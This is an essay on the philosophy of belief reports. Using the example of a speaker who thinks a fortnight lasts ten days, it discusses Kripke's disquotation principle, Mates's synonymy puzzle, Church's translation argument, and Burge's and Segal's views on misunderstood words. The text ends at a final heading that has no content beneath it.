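# Does sincere assent show what a speaker believes?

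## How do we get from what someone says to what they believe?

A belief report is a sentence in which one person states what another takes to be true, such as "Alma believes that the shop is shut". Most of these reports rest on speech. For example, Alma says that the shop is shut, and her neighbour, who has no reason to think she is lying or joking, reports her belief in the words she used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* (2000) traces the philosophical debate about belief reports to a puzzle that the German logician Gottlob Frege posed in 1892. Part of that debate concerns the inference the neighbour made without noticing, from Alma's sincere statement to her belief.

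Inferring what someone believes from a remark about a shop seems harmless. Now suppose Alma, a fluent English speaker who uses the word "fortnight" in conversation without trouble, sincerely says, "A fortnight lasts ten days," and it isn't a slip of the tongue. In English, "fortnight" means fourteen days. What does she believe?

Suppose a speaker sincerely says, "A fortnight lasts ten days." The simplest answer is to reuse her words and say she believes that a fortnight lasts ten days. But we use "fortnight" to mean fourteen days, so we would seem to be crediting her with the thought that fourteen days last ten, which is a strange thing for a competent adult to think. Perhaps she believes instead that a ten-day period lasts ten days, which is true but hardly worth saying. Or perhaps she has what philosophers call a metalinguistic belief, a belief about words, and thinks that the English word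 "fortnight" applies to periods of ten days. She could have this belief and one of the others, but the answers differ on whether she is wrong and what she is wrong about.

### Beliefs, sentences and propositions

To believe something, in the sense used here, is to take it to be true. Speech is only one sign of belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. That person will tell people so and object when they deny it, but will also skate warily and picture accidents.

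The content of a belief is what the person believes, and we state it with the words after "believes that." Two skaters who believe that the ice is thin have beliefs with the same content, even if one read a sign and the other heard a crack.

Different sentences can have the same content. An English speaker can use "Snow is white" to say the same thing that a French speaker says with "La neige est blanche". Philosophers call the thing said a proposition, and many of them hold that propositions are what we believe. Two expressions in a single language that have the same meaning are synonyms. *Interpretative Modesty* (McCullagh 2018) uses the pair "bet" and "wager", and "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" are about as plausible an example.

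An idiolect is one person's own version of a language, including how they understand its words. If Alma's grandfather calls every fizzy drink "lemonade", his idiolect differs from his grocer's on that word, though both speak English.

### The disquotation principle

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the neighbour's step its standard formulation in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979). If a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then that speaker believes that p, where "p" stands in for any suitable English sentence. The principle is called "disquotation" because it removes the quotation marks from the sentence the speaker accepts, so that the reporter can use that sentence to give the content of her belief.

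The principle has three main qualifications: the speaker must be normal, and she must assent on reflection and sincerely. A normal speaker uses all the words of the sentence in a standard way and combines them by the usual grammar, so that she means by the sentence what an English speaker should mean by it. To count as normal for "London is pretty", she must use "London" as a name of London and "is pretty" to call the place attractive. "On reflection" excludes assent that comes from inattention or momentary confusion about words. "Sincerely" excludes lies, acting and irony. Kripke thought that the principle, understood this way, was "a self-evident truth", though he feared that some astute reader would find a qualification he had missed.

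Some philosophers qualify the principle that a speaker believes what she sincerely assents to. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, adds "under normal circumstances" to exclude cases such as a speaker under hypnosis, or one controlled by a demon who makes her signal agreement when she intends to disagree. Kemmerling (2006) adds "other things being equal". He compares the principle to "ripe lemons are yellow", which painting a lemon blue would not refute. On his view, assent creates a presumption of belief that hearers may rely on until they learn of something abnormal in the case.

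The two amendments look alike, but Kemmerling allows that a normal speaker can assent sincerely and reflectively and still lack the belief, whereas Salmon rules this out. He defines sincere assent as assent that the speaker gives because she believes the proposition she takes the sentence to express. With this definition and matching ones for "normal speaker" and "reflects", the principle is true by logic, given what English sentences mean. Salmon acknowledges that he is not trying to capture the everyday sense of these terms. His definitions also make the principle much less useful to a hearer in doubt, because to establish that Alma's assent is sincere in Salmon's sense, her neighbour would already have to establish that she gave it because of a belief.

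Kripke also gives a strengthened version, which says that a normal speaker who is not reticent believes that p if and only if she is disposed to assent to "p" sincerely and on reflection. The condition about reticence allows for people who keep their beliefs to themselves out of shyness, secrecy or a wish not to offend. Under this version, a lack of assent can also be evidence that a speaker lacks a belief. For example, if Alma is a normal speaker who is not reticent, and she is not disposed to agree that a fortnight lasts fourteen days, then she does not believe that it does.

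This added half is less secure. Salmon defends the weak principle as close to a definition but rejects the strengthened one. He argues that careful thought can settle that one believes something, but that a person who concludes she does not believe something may be mistaken, since she may believe the same proposition in other words and fail to recognise it. The standard case is Kripke's Pierre, who agrees in French that "Londres" is pretty and denies in English that "London" is. For many purposes the weak principle is enough. If Alma is a normal speaker who assents to "A fortnight does not last fourteen days", and she is logical enough not to hold a flat contradiction after thinking it over, then the weak principle already supports the conclusion that she does not believe that a fortnight lasts fourteen days.

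Neither version applies directly to sentences with words like "I", "you" and "now", whose reference shifts with the speaker, the hearer or the time. Kripke's example is "You are wonderful". Someone who assents to it need not believe that you, the reader of his article, are wonderful. Similarly, if Alma says "I am hungry now" at noon, her neighbour cannot report at six o'clock, "Alma believes that I am hungry now." To keep the content, he has to change the words and say that at noon she believed that she was hungry. One formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry covers such cases by saying that the speaker believes, at the time of the context, what the sentence expresses in that context. Ambiguous sentences need a similar precaution. Salmon notes that "London is pretty" could describe London, Ontario, so the reporter must read the sentence as the speaker read it. "A fortnight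 lasts ten days" contains no shifting words and no obvious ambiguity, so something else must explain whatever is wrong in Alma's case.

### The inference, step by step

Disquotation looks like a single move because speaker and reporter use the same string of words. Salmon takes it apart into two. First, a normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes the proposition that the sentence expresses in her language. Second, there is a truism about English, such as that "London is pretty" expresses the proposition that London is pretty. For a case like Alma's it helps to cut more finely, and to keep what the sentence means to her apart from what it means to the person who reports her:

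1. Alma accepts the sentence S as true.
2. S, as Alma understands it, means that p. So Alma believes that p.
3. S, as the reporter uses it, also means that p.
4. So the reporter is right to say "Alma believes that p", with S itself in the place of "p".

Hardly anyone notices step 3 between speakers of the same language, but it is much easier to see when the speaker is foreign. If a Frenchman sincerely assents to "Dieu existe", we conclude that he believes that God exists, and we have plainly translated his sentence. Kripke, crediting the point to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, observes that we tacitly do the same with one another. When I treat Peter as a speaker of my language, I translate his idiolect into mine, each word into the identical word. This is called homophonic translation. A face-value report relies on it, since the reporter repeats the speaker's words with the reporter's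 own meaning.

The inference from what someone says to what they believe can fail at different steps. Suppose Alma knows how long a fortnight is, but says "ten days" to get rid of a guest early. She does not accept the sentence she utters, so step 1 fails. Step 1 also fails if she means to say "fourteen" but says "ten" by mistake. She would correct that mistake on a moment's thought, which is why the assent must be reflective.

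With parroting, the inference fails one step later. A child who has picked up the sentence from a rhyme, with no idea what a fortnight is, may well accept it, in the sense that she trusts whoever taught it to her. But she doesn't understand any definite p by it. Her assent supports at most the conclusion that she believes the sentence is true, which is a belief about the sentence and doesn't show what she thinks about fortnights.

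At first sight, when a speaker misunderstands a sentence, steps 1 and 2 still hold but step 3 fails. Alma accepts the sentence and understands something by it, but the reporter means something else by it.

Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, describe a similar speaker, Hal, who applies the word "prime" to any number that is one less than a cube. He correctly works out that 26 is 27 minus 1, and he asserts that 26 is prime. Tancredi and Sharvit hold that one can truly say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is *prime*." The reporter uses "prime" first in Hal's sense and then in the ordinary sense, so the report does not contradict itself. The words of a belief report therefore do not always carry the reporter's own meaning, and a hearer may have to work out whose meaning is intended.

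They compare Hal, who calculates correctly but misunderstands a word, with Mary, who writes in a test that 1+4 = 7. Mary has shown in class that she understands her terms but makes a regular mistake in calculation. Alma's sentence could come from a speaker of either sort. A man who knows that a fortnight is two weeks of seven days each, but who adds seven and seven badly, might also say "A fortnight lasts ten days", and for him the face-value report would be correct. A hearer could distinguish him from Alma only with further evidence about the two of them.

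A failure at step 3 undermines the report but doesn't change what the speaker believes. Kripke illustrates this with a view about names that he rejects and ascribes to Frege and Bertrand Russell. On that view, different speakers attach different senses to a name like "Cicero", so strictly speaking each has their own idiolect. If the view is right, a reporter cannot simply repeat Jones's words to say what Jones believes. Jones can still describe his belief in his own words, and the reporter can grant that the description is true in Jones's idiolect. If the reporter finds out which senses Jones has in mind, he can coin new names for them. Alma's neighbour could likewise introduce "tenday" as a word for ten-day periods and report that Alma believes that a tenday lasts ten days.

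It is not obvious that he would then have her belief right. Alma presumably wants to use "fortnight" as everyone around her does, and if she learned of her mistake, she might well say that she had been wrong about how long a fortnight is. Some philosophers conclude from such facts that the word has its public meaning even when she uses it. If so, step 3 holds after all, and the face-value report is correct, however odd it sounds.

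Kripke's principle covers only speakers who use their words in the standard way. It does not settle what other speakers believe, so the fact that it does not apply to a speaker does not show that she lacks the belief. Kripke himself draws this conclusion about a speaker who agrees that Jones is a doctor but not that he is a physician. He says that while the speaker is confused, disquotation gives no straightforward answer to whether the speaker believes that Jones is a doctor.

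### Whether there is a belief, and which belief it is

We can ask whether a speaker's statement shows that she has a belief at all, and we can separately ask whether it shows which belief she has.

Lies and slips raise doubts about whether people believe what they say, and so does conduct that does not match their sincere words. Schwitzgebel discusses someone who sincerely avows that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts in ways that appear inconsistent with that belief. In his view, the person judges that the races are equal but is in an in-between state of belief. The opposing view, intellectualism, gives priority to speech and conscious judgement, so it holds that such people believe what they say. Marley-Payne argues against it in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. If Schwitzgebel is right, the disquotation principle has exceptions that have nothing to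 do with language, because a speaker can understand and mean every word of an avowal without fully believing it.

The puzzles about meaning mostly concern the second question, which is the one Alma's case raises. We can accept that she believes something when she speaks, but it is hard to say what, and it would be hard even if all her behaviour agreed with her words.

The problem is also more common than Alma's odd remark suggests, because most uses of a misunderstood word sound ordinary. If Alma had said "The builders will be here for a fortnight", her neighbour would have reported that she believes the builders will be here for a fortnight. Quine's maxim that a startlingly false assertion probably hides a difference of language would not have helped him, since nothing would have startled him. Kemmerling distinguishes between what the people in such a story know and what its readers know.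 Given what the neighbour knows, his report is justified, but anyone who has heard Alma say how long a fortnight is has reason to hesitate over it. The neighbour might discover her misunderstanding if she asks on the eleventh day why the builders are still there.

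## Can someone believe one of two synonymous sentences and not the other?

Before the eleventh day, Alma's neighbour could have asked her whether the builders would be there for a period of fourteen days, and she would have said no. She accepts "The builders will be here for a fortnight" and rejects "The builders will be here for a period of fourteen days", although the two sentences mean the same in English. If what she believes is simply what a sentence means, she should believe both or neither, but her sincere answers fit neither case.

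In the 1950s, philosophers discussed a version of the problem that can't be explained by a mistake like hers about a word, because the person understands both sentences and still treats them differently.

### Carnap's criterion

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), the logician Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for when one sentence can replace another after "believes that" without making a true report false. He called two expressions L-equivalent, or alike in intension, if the rules of the language alone guarantee that they apply to the same things or, for whole sentences, have the same truth value.

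L-equivalent sentences can express different beliefs. All truths of logic are L-equivalent to one another, but someone who accepts "If it is raining, it is raining" may well not accept a theorem that takes ten pages to prove. Carnap therefore required more than L-equivalence. He proposed that two sentences express the same belief if they are intensionally isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure and each part of one has the same intension as the matching part of the other.

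The American logician Alonzo Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, argued that Carnap's criterion was still too loose. Let P apply to the positive whole numbers below 3, and let Q apply to a number n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, there are no such x, y and z when n is greater than 2. Church assumed for the example that the theorem was provable, and Andrew Wiles proved it four decades later. P and Q are then L-equivalent, so by Carnap's criterion "Some number is Q but not P" expresses the same belief as "Some number is P but not P". But the first is the claim that Fermat was wrong, which a sensible mathematician could have believed in 1954, and the second is absurd.

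Church therefore replaced L-equivalence with synonymy. He also allowed swaps between a single word and a synonymous phrase, which Carnap's part-by-part matching did not permit. Alma's two sentences about the builders express the same belief under this amended criterion, which Church called synonymous isomorphism.

### Mates's doubter

The American philosopher Benson Mates had already made trouble for any criterion of this kind, in a brief remark in his paper *Synonymity* (1950). Take two sentences, D and D′, that supposedly express the same belief. Church's choice for D was "The seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a fortnight", and D′ has "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight". Now compare two longer sentences:

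- The repeating sentence: Whoever believes that D believes that D.
- The mixed sentence: Whoever believes that D believes that D′.

If two synonymous sentences, D and D′, are interchangeable, then "Whoever believes that D believes that D" should mean the same as "Whoever believes that D believes that D′", and anyone who doubts one should doubt the other. But nobody seems to doubt the first, and some people do seem to doubt the second, apparently including any philosopher who has wondered whether synonyms always express the same belief. Church noted that it doesn't matter who has actually doubted what, since the possibility of doubting one without the other is enough. He added that it would be hard to find a proposition that no philosopher could doubt.

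Unlike Alma, who is wrong about what "fortnight" means, this doubter knows English well and has a doubt about what other people believe. Salmon (1993) reports in *A Problem in the Frege-Church Theory of Sense and Denotation* that Mates counted an account of synonymy as adequate only if synonyms could replace each other in every sentence of the language without changing its truth value. By that standard, if a possible doubter exists for every pair of expressions, a language has no synonyms.

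Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, thought this too drastic and tried to save synonymy in 1954. As Cheng (2016) reconstructs his proposal in *Compositionality and Believing That*, the sense of a sentence depends on its logical structure as well as the senses of its parts. If "Hellene" is a synonym for "Greek", "All Greeks are Greeks" repeats a term and is true by its form alone, while "All Greeks are Hellenes" does not have that form. So the two sentences can differ in meaning even though "Greek" and "Hellene" do not. The repeating and mixed sentences differ in the same way, which would explain how someone can doubt only one of them.

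Putnam's repair depends on how Mates built his example. Scheffler (1955), in *On Synonymy and Indirect Discourse*, reports a counterexample from Noam Chomsky that uses three synonymous sentences, A, B and C. "Whoever believes that A believes that B" has the same form as "Whoever believes that A believes that C", and neither repeats a clause. Yet it seems just as possible to doubt one and not the other.

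### Church's translation

Church thought the repair unnecessary, because in his view nobody has the doubt that Mates describes. His argument goes through German:

1. German has no single word for "fortnight". The literal translation is "Zeitraum von vierzehn Tagen", which is also the translation of "period of fourteen days".
2. D and D′ therefore have the same German translation, and so do the repeating sentence and the mixed sentence.
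3. German is not defective for lacking the word. Otherwise it would also be defective for lacking a word for a period of fifty-four days and six hours. "Fortnight" is "a dispensable linguistic luxury".
4. Now translate the report that Mates doubts the mixed sentence but does not doubt the repeating one. In German this becomes a report that Mates doubts something and does not doubt that very thing, which is a contradiction.
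5. The soundness of the reasoning cannot depend on whether we carry it out in English or German. So Mates does not have the doubt, "whatever he himself may tell us".

According to Church, Mates really doubts a claim about English, namely that whoever fits the English words "believes that the seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the same words with "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight". A German translation of this claim keeps the quoted phrases in English, so they remain different. Someone can therefore doubt this claim without contradiction while accepting the one that quotes the same phrase twice.

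This conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from sincere speech. Mates was a fluent speaker who had thought hard about the sentence and wasn't joking. By the disquotation principle, if such a speaker says "Not everyone who believes that D believes that D′", he believes it. Church replies that Mates has mistaken a belief about words for a belief about people.

Tyler Burge objected that Church can't yet know that his German translation is correct, because a good translation has to preserve truth value, and Church and Mates disagree about the truth value of the report in step 4. Salmon answers that a person who understands two languages can translate a sentence literally without any opinion about whether it is true, because the aim is to preserve what the sentence means.

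Scheffler raises a related objection that is harder to answer. He points out that Church takes two sentences to represent the same reasoning because they translate each other. But this presupposes part of an answer to the question Church and Mates disagree about, which is when beliefs are the same. Mates could deny that a translation of this kind always preserves the truth of a belief report.

Scheffler is right that Church cannot force Mates to give in, but the translation shows what Mates would have to accept. If Mates is right, English speakers who adopt a one-word abbreviation for an existing phrase can then state facts about people's beliefs that they couldn't state before. Salmon finds this implausible enough to refute Mates. Mates might find it tolerable, since a German could still record that Alma accepts one English sentence and rejects another, though not express this as a difference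 in what she believes about the builders.

Scheffler also accuses Church of being selective about which speakers he believes. Church's argument against Carnap relies on the fact that people could believe Fermat was wrong without believing an absurdity. Scheffler imagines a man, confused by "optician", "oculist" and "optometrist", who says he believes that eye-doctors are eye-doctors but not that eye-doctors are oculists, and asks why Church shouldn't believe him too. If Church may reinterpret this man as doubting something about words, Carnap could do the same with the doubter of Fermat and keep his original criterion. Church does have a reason to treat the two cases differently: German needs one expression for "is less than 3" and another for the condition about x, y and z, so the two Fermat sentences stay distinct in translation without any quoted English. But only someone who already accepts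 translation as a test of sameness of belief would find this reason convincing.

Church himself may have had difficulty accepting the translation test everywhere. Salmon gives the example of a statement identifying the proposition that Holmes has an older brother with the proposition that he has an older male sibling. Someone can learn something from this statement, and in a 1946 review Church seems to have explained this by saying that the phrases naming the two propositions differ in sense. But when translated into a language with no word for "brother", the statement becomes a bare identity of the form "a is a". Salmon keeps the translation test and gives up Church's explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* reports that C. Anthony Anderson would rather give up the reply to Mates.

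The same entry raises a simpler question that Church never addressed. How could anyone who understands both "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" doubt the claim about English that Church puts in place of Mates's doubt? Alma could doubt it because she doesn't know what "fortnight" means, but Church's doubter does know.

### Kripke's appeal to confusion

In the footnotes to *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke tries to answer Mates without relying on translation. He begins with simple sentences containing the synonyms "doctor" and "physician". He suggests that if two words are synonymous, a reflective speaker with no linguistic or conceptual confusion who assents to a simple sentence containing one will also assent to the sentence containing the other. So a speaker who assents to "Doctors are happy" but not to "Physicians are happy" must be confused. Disquotation therefore does not apply to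 her, and we have no reason yet to think that anyone believes that doctors are happy without believing that physicians are.

Mates's doubter accepts a more complicated sentence: "Not all who believe that doctors are happy believe that physicians are happy." Kripke suggests that the doubter may not realise that the words are synonymous, in which case he is confused like the first speaker. Or he may realise it, but have met a confused speaker and wrongly applied disquotation to her. In that case Kripke suspects a deeper confusion, perhaps about the logic of belief itself. As an extreme comparison, he imagines a person who thinks that anyone who dissents from "Doctors are happy" thereby shows a belief that doctors are happy. If that person announced, "Many believe that doctors are happy", we would hardly credit him with the belief his words express, because he doesn't seem to know what belief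 is.

On either account the doubter is confused, and we can't infer from his words that he has the doubt Mates needs. Kripke says that he is not completely sure of this answer, and that there is "a case for" it.

### The observer who takes a confused speaker at her word

In *Interpretative Modesty*, McCullagh argues that Kripke's appeal to confusion doesn't rule out the doubter. Suppose a speaker assents to "Doctors are happy" and to "Physicians are not happy". An observer mistakes her for a normal speaker who has thought about what she is saying. He concludes from her assent that she believes that doctors are happy and does not believe that physicians are happy. He therefore doubts that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that physicians are happy, but he has no new reason to doubt that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy.

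Mates needs only for the observer to have a doubt, whether or not he has good grounds for it. We can agree with Kripke that the speaker is confused and that the observer should not have applied disquotation to her. But the observer did apply it, and formed a doubt as a result.

Kripke therefore has to show that the observer is confused too. This requires a principle McCullagh calls Transmission: if only a confused person could accept a simple sentence while rejecting its synonymous variant, then only a confused person could accept "She believes that p" while rejecting the same report with the synonym substituted. Given Transmission, disquotation doesn't apply to the observer either, so we can't use his words to establish what he doubts.

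But we can add another person to the story. A reader who hears about the observer takes him at his word, so she believes that he doubts the mixed sentence about doctors and physicians but does not believe that he doubts the repeating one. This gives Mates a new example with one more layer of belief. Transmission does not cover her because it starts from simple sentences. If we extended it by one level, it still would not cover a further person who takes the reader at her word. To cover everyone in the series, Kripke needs a principle that applies to sentences of every complexity and under which each person counts as confused. McCullagh calls this principle Transmission+.

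Kripke says that Mates's problem would not arise in a world where nobody was confused in this way, nobody thought anyone else was, nobody thought that anyone thought so, and so on. McCullagh replies that the problem could still arise there. The observer thinks the speaker is normal, so he does not think she is confused. She may not be confused either, since he could have misheard a competent speaker and drawn the same conclusion.

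Much therefore depends on whether the principle is true, and McCullagh has a good reason to reject even the weaker version. He borrows an example from a 1992 paper by Steven Rieber, in which a character called Joan correctly uses "bet" and "wager" interchangeably whenever she talks about betting. But she reasonably doubts that the words are synonymous, because she has often taken two words for synonyms and then learned of some slight difference between them.

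Like Joan, an observer can pass Kripke's test for being free of confusion about "doctor" and "physician" without believing that the words are synonyms. He passes because he never accepts a simple sentence with one word while rejecting the same sentence with the other. When someone else treats the words differently, he can reasonably suppose that she has noticed a difference he has missed, and accept that she believes what she says.

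A defender of Kripke could insist that nobody fully understands a pair of synonyms without knowing that they are synonyms, but this would be a very demanding standard. Church admitted in a note that he had to decide more or less arbitrarily that "fortnight" is synonymous with "a period of fourteen days" and not with "a period of two weeks", because the dictionaries were inconclusive or inconsistent. If lexicographers can disagree about whether two expressions are synonymous, an ordinary speaker can doubt it without being confused.

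This kind of caution has limits. Joan may wonder whether sharper speakers would find a difference in meaning between "bet" and "wager", but she can't reasonably wonder whether they would find a round thing that has no shape. McCullagh concludes that competent speakers have to respect many connections of meaning even when they report other people's beliefs. Synonymy is unusual because it is the finest connection of all, so suspecting even a very small difference is enough to put it in doubt.

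### Whether the translation argument survives

McCullagh's example of the observer doesn't show that any step of Church's argument is mistaken. If we translate the story into a language with one word for both "doctor" and "physician", the report that the observer doubts the mixed sentence but not the repeating one again becomes a contradiction. Adding more people doesn't help Mates, because the translator replaces both words at every level. Translation gives Church the generality that Kripke could get only from Transmission+.

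The argument is harder to accept, though, once the observer resembles Joan. Previously, a supporter of Church could set aside the observer's words by saying he was confused. Now the observer is a normal speaker who is sincere and has reflected, so disquotation implies that he has the doubt, and translation implies that he can't have it while accepting the repeating sentence. Kripke partly anticipated this, remarking that if Mates's and Church's intuitions were both correct, we might get a paradox like the one about Pierre.

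Joan's case also helps Church somewhat, because it answers a question he left open by showing how someone who understands two synonyms can still have a doubt about the words. But that need not be her only doubt. She will also hesitate to say that whoever believes that Tom made a bet believes that Tom made a wager, and she will think her doubt is about people, not English.

Cheng thinks behaviour can decide the matter, and describes a student who needs a lawyer but walks past an "attorney" sign because he never learned that attorneys are lawyers. By Church's reasoning, the student does believe that attorneys are lawyers, since he believes that lawyers are lawyers. Cheng asks why the student didn't go in, if he believed this. Church can reply that the student doesn't know that the English word "attorney" applies to lawyers. This ignorance about a word explains his behaviour just as well as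 ignorance about attorneys would, so the behaviour doesn't favour either side.

Salmon suggests a way to keep the translation test without overruling the doubter. He says the test does not depend on Church's claim that the doubt is really about words. It shows only that the reports that the observer doubts the mixed sentence and that he doubts the repeating one are either both true or both false. Church took both to be false, but they could both be true, and the observer could doubt the repeating sentence without realising it.

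This sounds odd, because the observer would readily assent to the repeating sentence. It is less odd if doubting something means believing it to be false. His assent to the repeating sentence then shows that he believes it, and his denial of the mixed sentence shows that he believes the same thing to be false. Both conclusions follow from the simple disquotation principle. We have to give up the further inference from his denial to a lack of belief, which assumes that a logical person who reflects will not hold a flat contradiction. That assumption is unsafe here, because he would have to learn that "doctor" and "physician" are synonyms before he could find the contradiction by reflecting.

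## What does a speaker who misunderstands a word believe?

The observer who wondered about doctors and physicians could use both words correctly. Alma, who thinks that a fortnight lasts ten days, has a poor grasp of the word "fortnight", which makes it hard to say what she believes even without an observer. The philosopher Tyler Burge considered speakers like her in *Belief and Synonymy* (1978), which Tancredi and Sharvit credit with an early appeal to people's private interpretations of words. Buckley writes in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions* that Burge concluded that synonyms are not interchangeable in belief reports. This means that replacing a word after "believes that" with a synonym can make a true report false.

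### Watson and the word "sibling"

Salmon illustrates the dispute with Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. He assumes, for the sake of the example, that "brother" means exactly the same as "male sibling". Watson readily accepts the sentence "Holmes has an older brother". But he isn't sure what exactly "sibling" means, so he hesitates over "Holmes has an older male sibling". Now compare two reports:

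- Watson believes that Holmes has an older brother.
- Watson believes that Holmes has an older male sibling.

Nobody doubts the "brother" report. According to Salmon, Burge doubts the "sibling" report because Watson hesitates over the sentence inside it. In Frege and Church's theory, the words after "believes that" stand for the proposition the person believes. The sentences inside the two reports express the same proposition, so on this theory the reports are either both true or both false.

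A defender of Frege and Church can reply that Watson is hesitating over a sentence, not over the proposition it expresses. Suppose he wonders whether "sibling" means only a half-brother or half-sister. If someone tells him that it means any brother or sister, he will accept the sentence at once, without learning anything about Holmes's family. According to Salmon, Church would say of Burge, as he said of Mates, that his real doubt is about an English sentence.

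Kripke's principles don't help Burge much here. Watson doesn't deny the "sibling" sentence, so only the strengthened principle could show that he lacks the belief. But that principle may not apply to him, because he may not use "sibling" in the normal way.

*Interpretative Modesty* mentions two of Burge's other reasons for his conclusion. One is that a very cautious person might refuse to infer anything about other people's beliefs beyond what is trivial. She could accept the "brother" report about Watson but not the "sibling" report. This shows how someone could doubt the "sibling" report, but not that it is false. The other reason is that logical form, which Putnam used to explain Mates's example, may also matter inside a single "believes that". But neither of Watson's sentences is true by its form, so this doesn't explain why he would believe only one of them.

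Many followers of Frege accept a principle about when contents differ. In the version Sakai quotes in *Between Coreference and Synonymy*, two contents are distinct if someone can rationally believe one and not the other. Watson is rational, so if he believes that Holmes has an older brother but does not believe that Holmes has an older male sibling, these are different contents. But we can't apply the principle until we know that he lacks the second belief, which is what is in dispute.

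I think the "sibling" report sounds wrong mainly because it is misleading.

Someone who hears the report will expect Watson to agree with those words, and he won't. But a misleading report can still be true. To show that this one is false, Burge would need a difference in what Watson thinks or does beyond his handling of the word "sibling", and the example contains none.

Frege's theory also allows a position between Burge's and Church's. Frege held that a sentence after "believes that" stands for its ordinary sense and expresses a further, indirect sense. Suppose that Watson's two sentences share their ordinary sense but differ in their indirect senses. Then the two reports credit him with the same belief but pick it out in different ways. The reports must have the same truth value, but they express different propositions, and someone could doubt one without doubting the other. Burge's doubt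 would be a real doubt about Watson, though a mistaken one. Salmon cites Owens's *Synonymy and the nonindividualistic model of the mental* (1986) in connection with this difference in indirect sense. Salmon does not accept the position, because it conflicts with Church's translation test.

### What is Alma wrong about?

Unlike Watson, who withholds judgement on a true sentence, Alma accepts the false sentence "A fortnight lasts ten days". Her belief could have the content that the sentence has in public English or in her idiolect, or it could be only a belief about the word "fortnight".

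On the public account, Alma believes that a fortnight lasts ten days, and she is wrong about fortnights. Buckley quotes a later paper in which Burge defends this kind of report, saying that a person can think with a concept she has not fully mastered and be mistaken about what it is.

The public account seems to give Alma the absurd belief that fourteen days last ten, but only if "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" are interchangeable after "believes that". If Burge's 1978 conclusion is right, they may not be, and we can accept the report with "fortnight" but reject the one with "period of fourteen days", which Alma would reject too. Someone who agrees with Church that the two are interchangeable must either credit her with the absurd belief or give up the public account of her case.

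Sakai's work suggests another reason to give it up. He distinguishes words like "fortnight", which have a single criterion, from words like "arthritis", which have a cluster of them. Someone can get one criterion in a cluster wrong and still have a minimal grasp of the concept. But Sakai holds that we can know without investigation that a fortnight is fourteen days, so a person who denies this seems not to have the concept at all. If that is right, the public account could work for many misunderstood words and still fail for Alma's. However, Alma knows that a fortnight is a fixed number of days and longer than a week, and it isn't obvious why this is too little for a minimal grasp.

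On the idiolect account, Alma's word "fortnight" means a ten-day period, so her belief is true but trivial. *Three Views of Language* describes the general picture behind this answer, in which we explain a person's beliefs by the contents of representations in her own idiolect or "language of thought", and these contents do not depend on facts about any public language.

The public and idiolect accounts differ on whether Alma expresses a true belief when she says that the builders will be there for a fortnight. Suppose that they stay for fourteen days. On the public account, her belief about the builders is true, but she also has the false belief that a fortnight lasts ten days. On the idiolect account, she falsely believes that the builders will stay for ten days, though she is right about the length of what she calls a fortnight. Both accounts explain her surprise on the eleventh day, so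 it does not favour the idiolect account. On the public account, she believes that the builders will stay for a fortnight and that a fortnight lasts ten days, so she expects them to leave after ten days.

The accounts also differ on how to describe the exchange when Alma's neighbour says that a fortnight lasts fourteen days and Alma denies it. On the public account, Alma and her neighbour disagree about how long a fortnight is. Tancredi and Sharvit, who work with idiolects, would call this a disagreement about language, because the two speakers attach different conditions to the word. On their view, people disagree about the facts when they attach the same conditions to their words and differ over what meets them. If Alma later looks the word up and says, "I was wrong about how long a fortnight is," a supporter of the idiolect account has to treat this as a loose way of saying that she was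 wrong about the word.

Gabriel Segal, whose argument Buckley examines, supports the idiolect account with a principle about rational speakers. If such a speaker sincerely and reflectively accepts both "a is F" and "b is not F", she expresses different concepts with "a" and "b". Alma says that the builders will stay for a fortnight but not for a period of fourteen days. By Segal's principle, she has two concepts where a competent speaker has one, so her "fortnight" concept is not the public one.

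One could use Burge's 1978 conclusion to deny that a competent speaker has only one concept here. Segal therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't use synonyms. He imagines a speaker who thinks the word "coffee" has two meanings, and accepts "All coffee comes from exotic countries" in one but rejects it in the other. The principle implies that this speaker has two concepts, although experts have only one.

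Owens rejects the principle in papers from 1989 and 1992. He grants that no rational person knowingly accepts a contradiction. But Segal must also assume that a person can tell by reflection alone whether two of her beliefs have the same content, and Owens thinks this is a questionable doctrine, which he traces to Descartes. He gives more weight to the disquotation principle because he thinks it is part of our ordinary understanding of sincere assent to a sentence one understands. This is a good reply to Segal, but it helps the public account of Alma only if she counts as understanding "fortnight". Kripke's requirement that a speaker use all her words in the standard way would exclude her.

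Buckley tries to reconcile the two sides with Burge's distinction between the concept that goes with a word and the explanation a speaker would give of the word on reflection, which is like an entry in a personal dictionary. Alma's entry for "fortnight" would be "period of ten days", even if she uses the word to express the public concept. Segal's principle then holds for entries, and the public account holds for concepts. Buckley offers this only as a rough outline. It explains how Alma can be rational and still have a false belief about fortnights, but anyone who wants to know what she expects of the builders will need to know her entry as well as her concept.

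The remaining account is that Alma has only a belief about a word. She surely believes that the English word "fortnight" applies to ten-day periods. But Burge warned in 1978, in a passage that Sakai quotes, that a belief can involve linguistic considerations without mentioning any words in its content. His example is "All vixens are female foxes". We learn something from it about how "vixen" and "female fox" are related, but it is still a truth about vixens. Similarly, "John is a student" is true exactly when the name "John" refers to someone to whom the word "student" applies, but a person who believes it has a belief about John.

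When Alma explains what "fortnight" means, it is fairly plausible that she is expressing a belief about the word. This is much less plausible when she talks about the builders, because that remark is about how long they will be in the house. To say what she believes about them, we have to give "fortnight" either its public meaning or her own. So the account based on beliefs about words can supplement the other two but can't replace them.

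### Reports that use the believer's meaning

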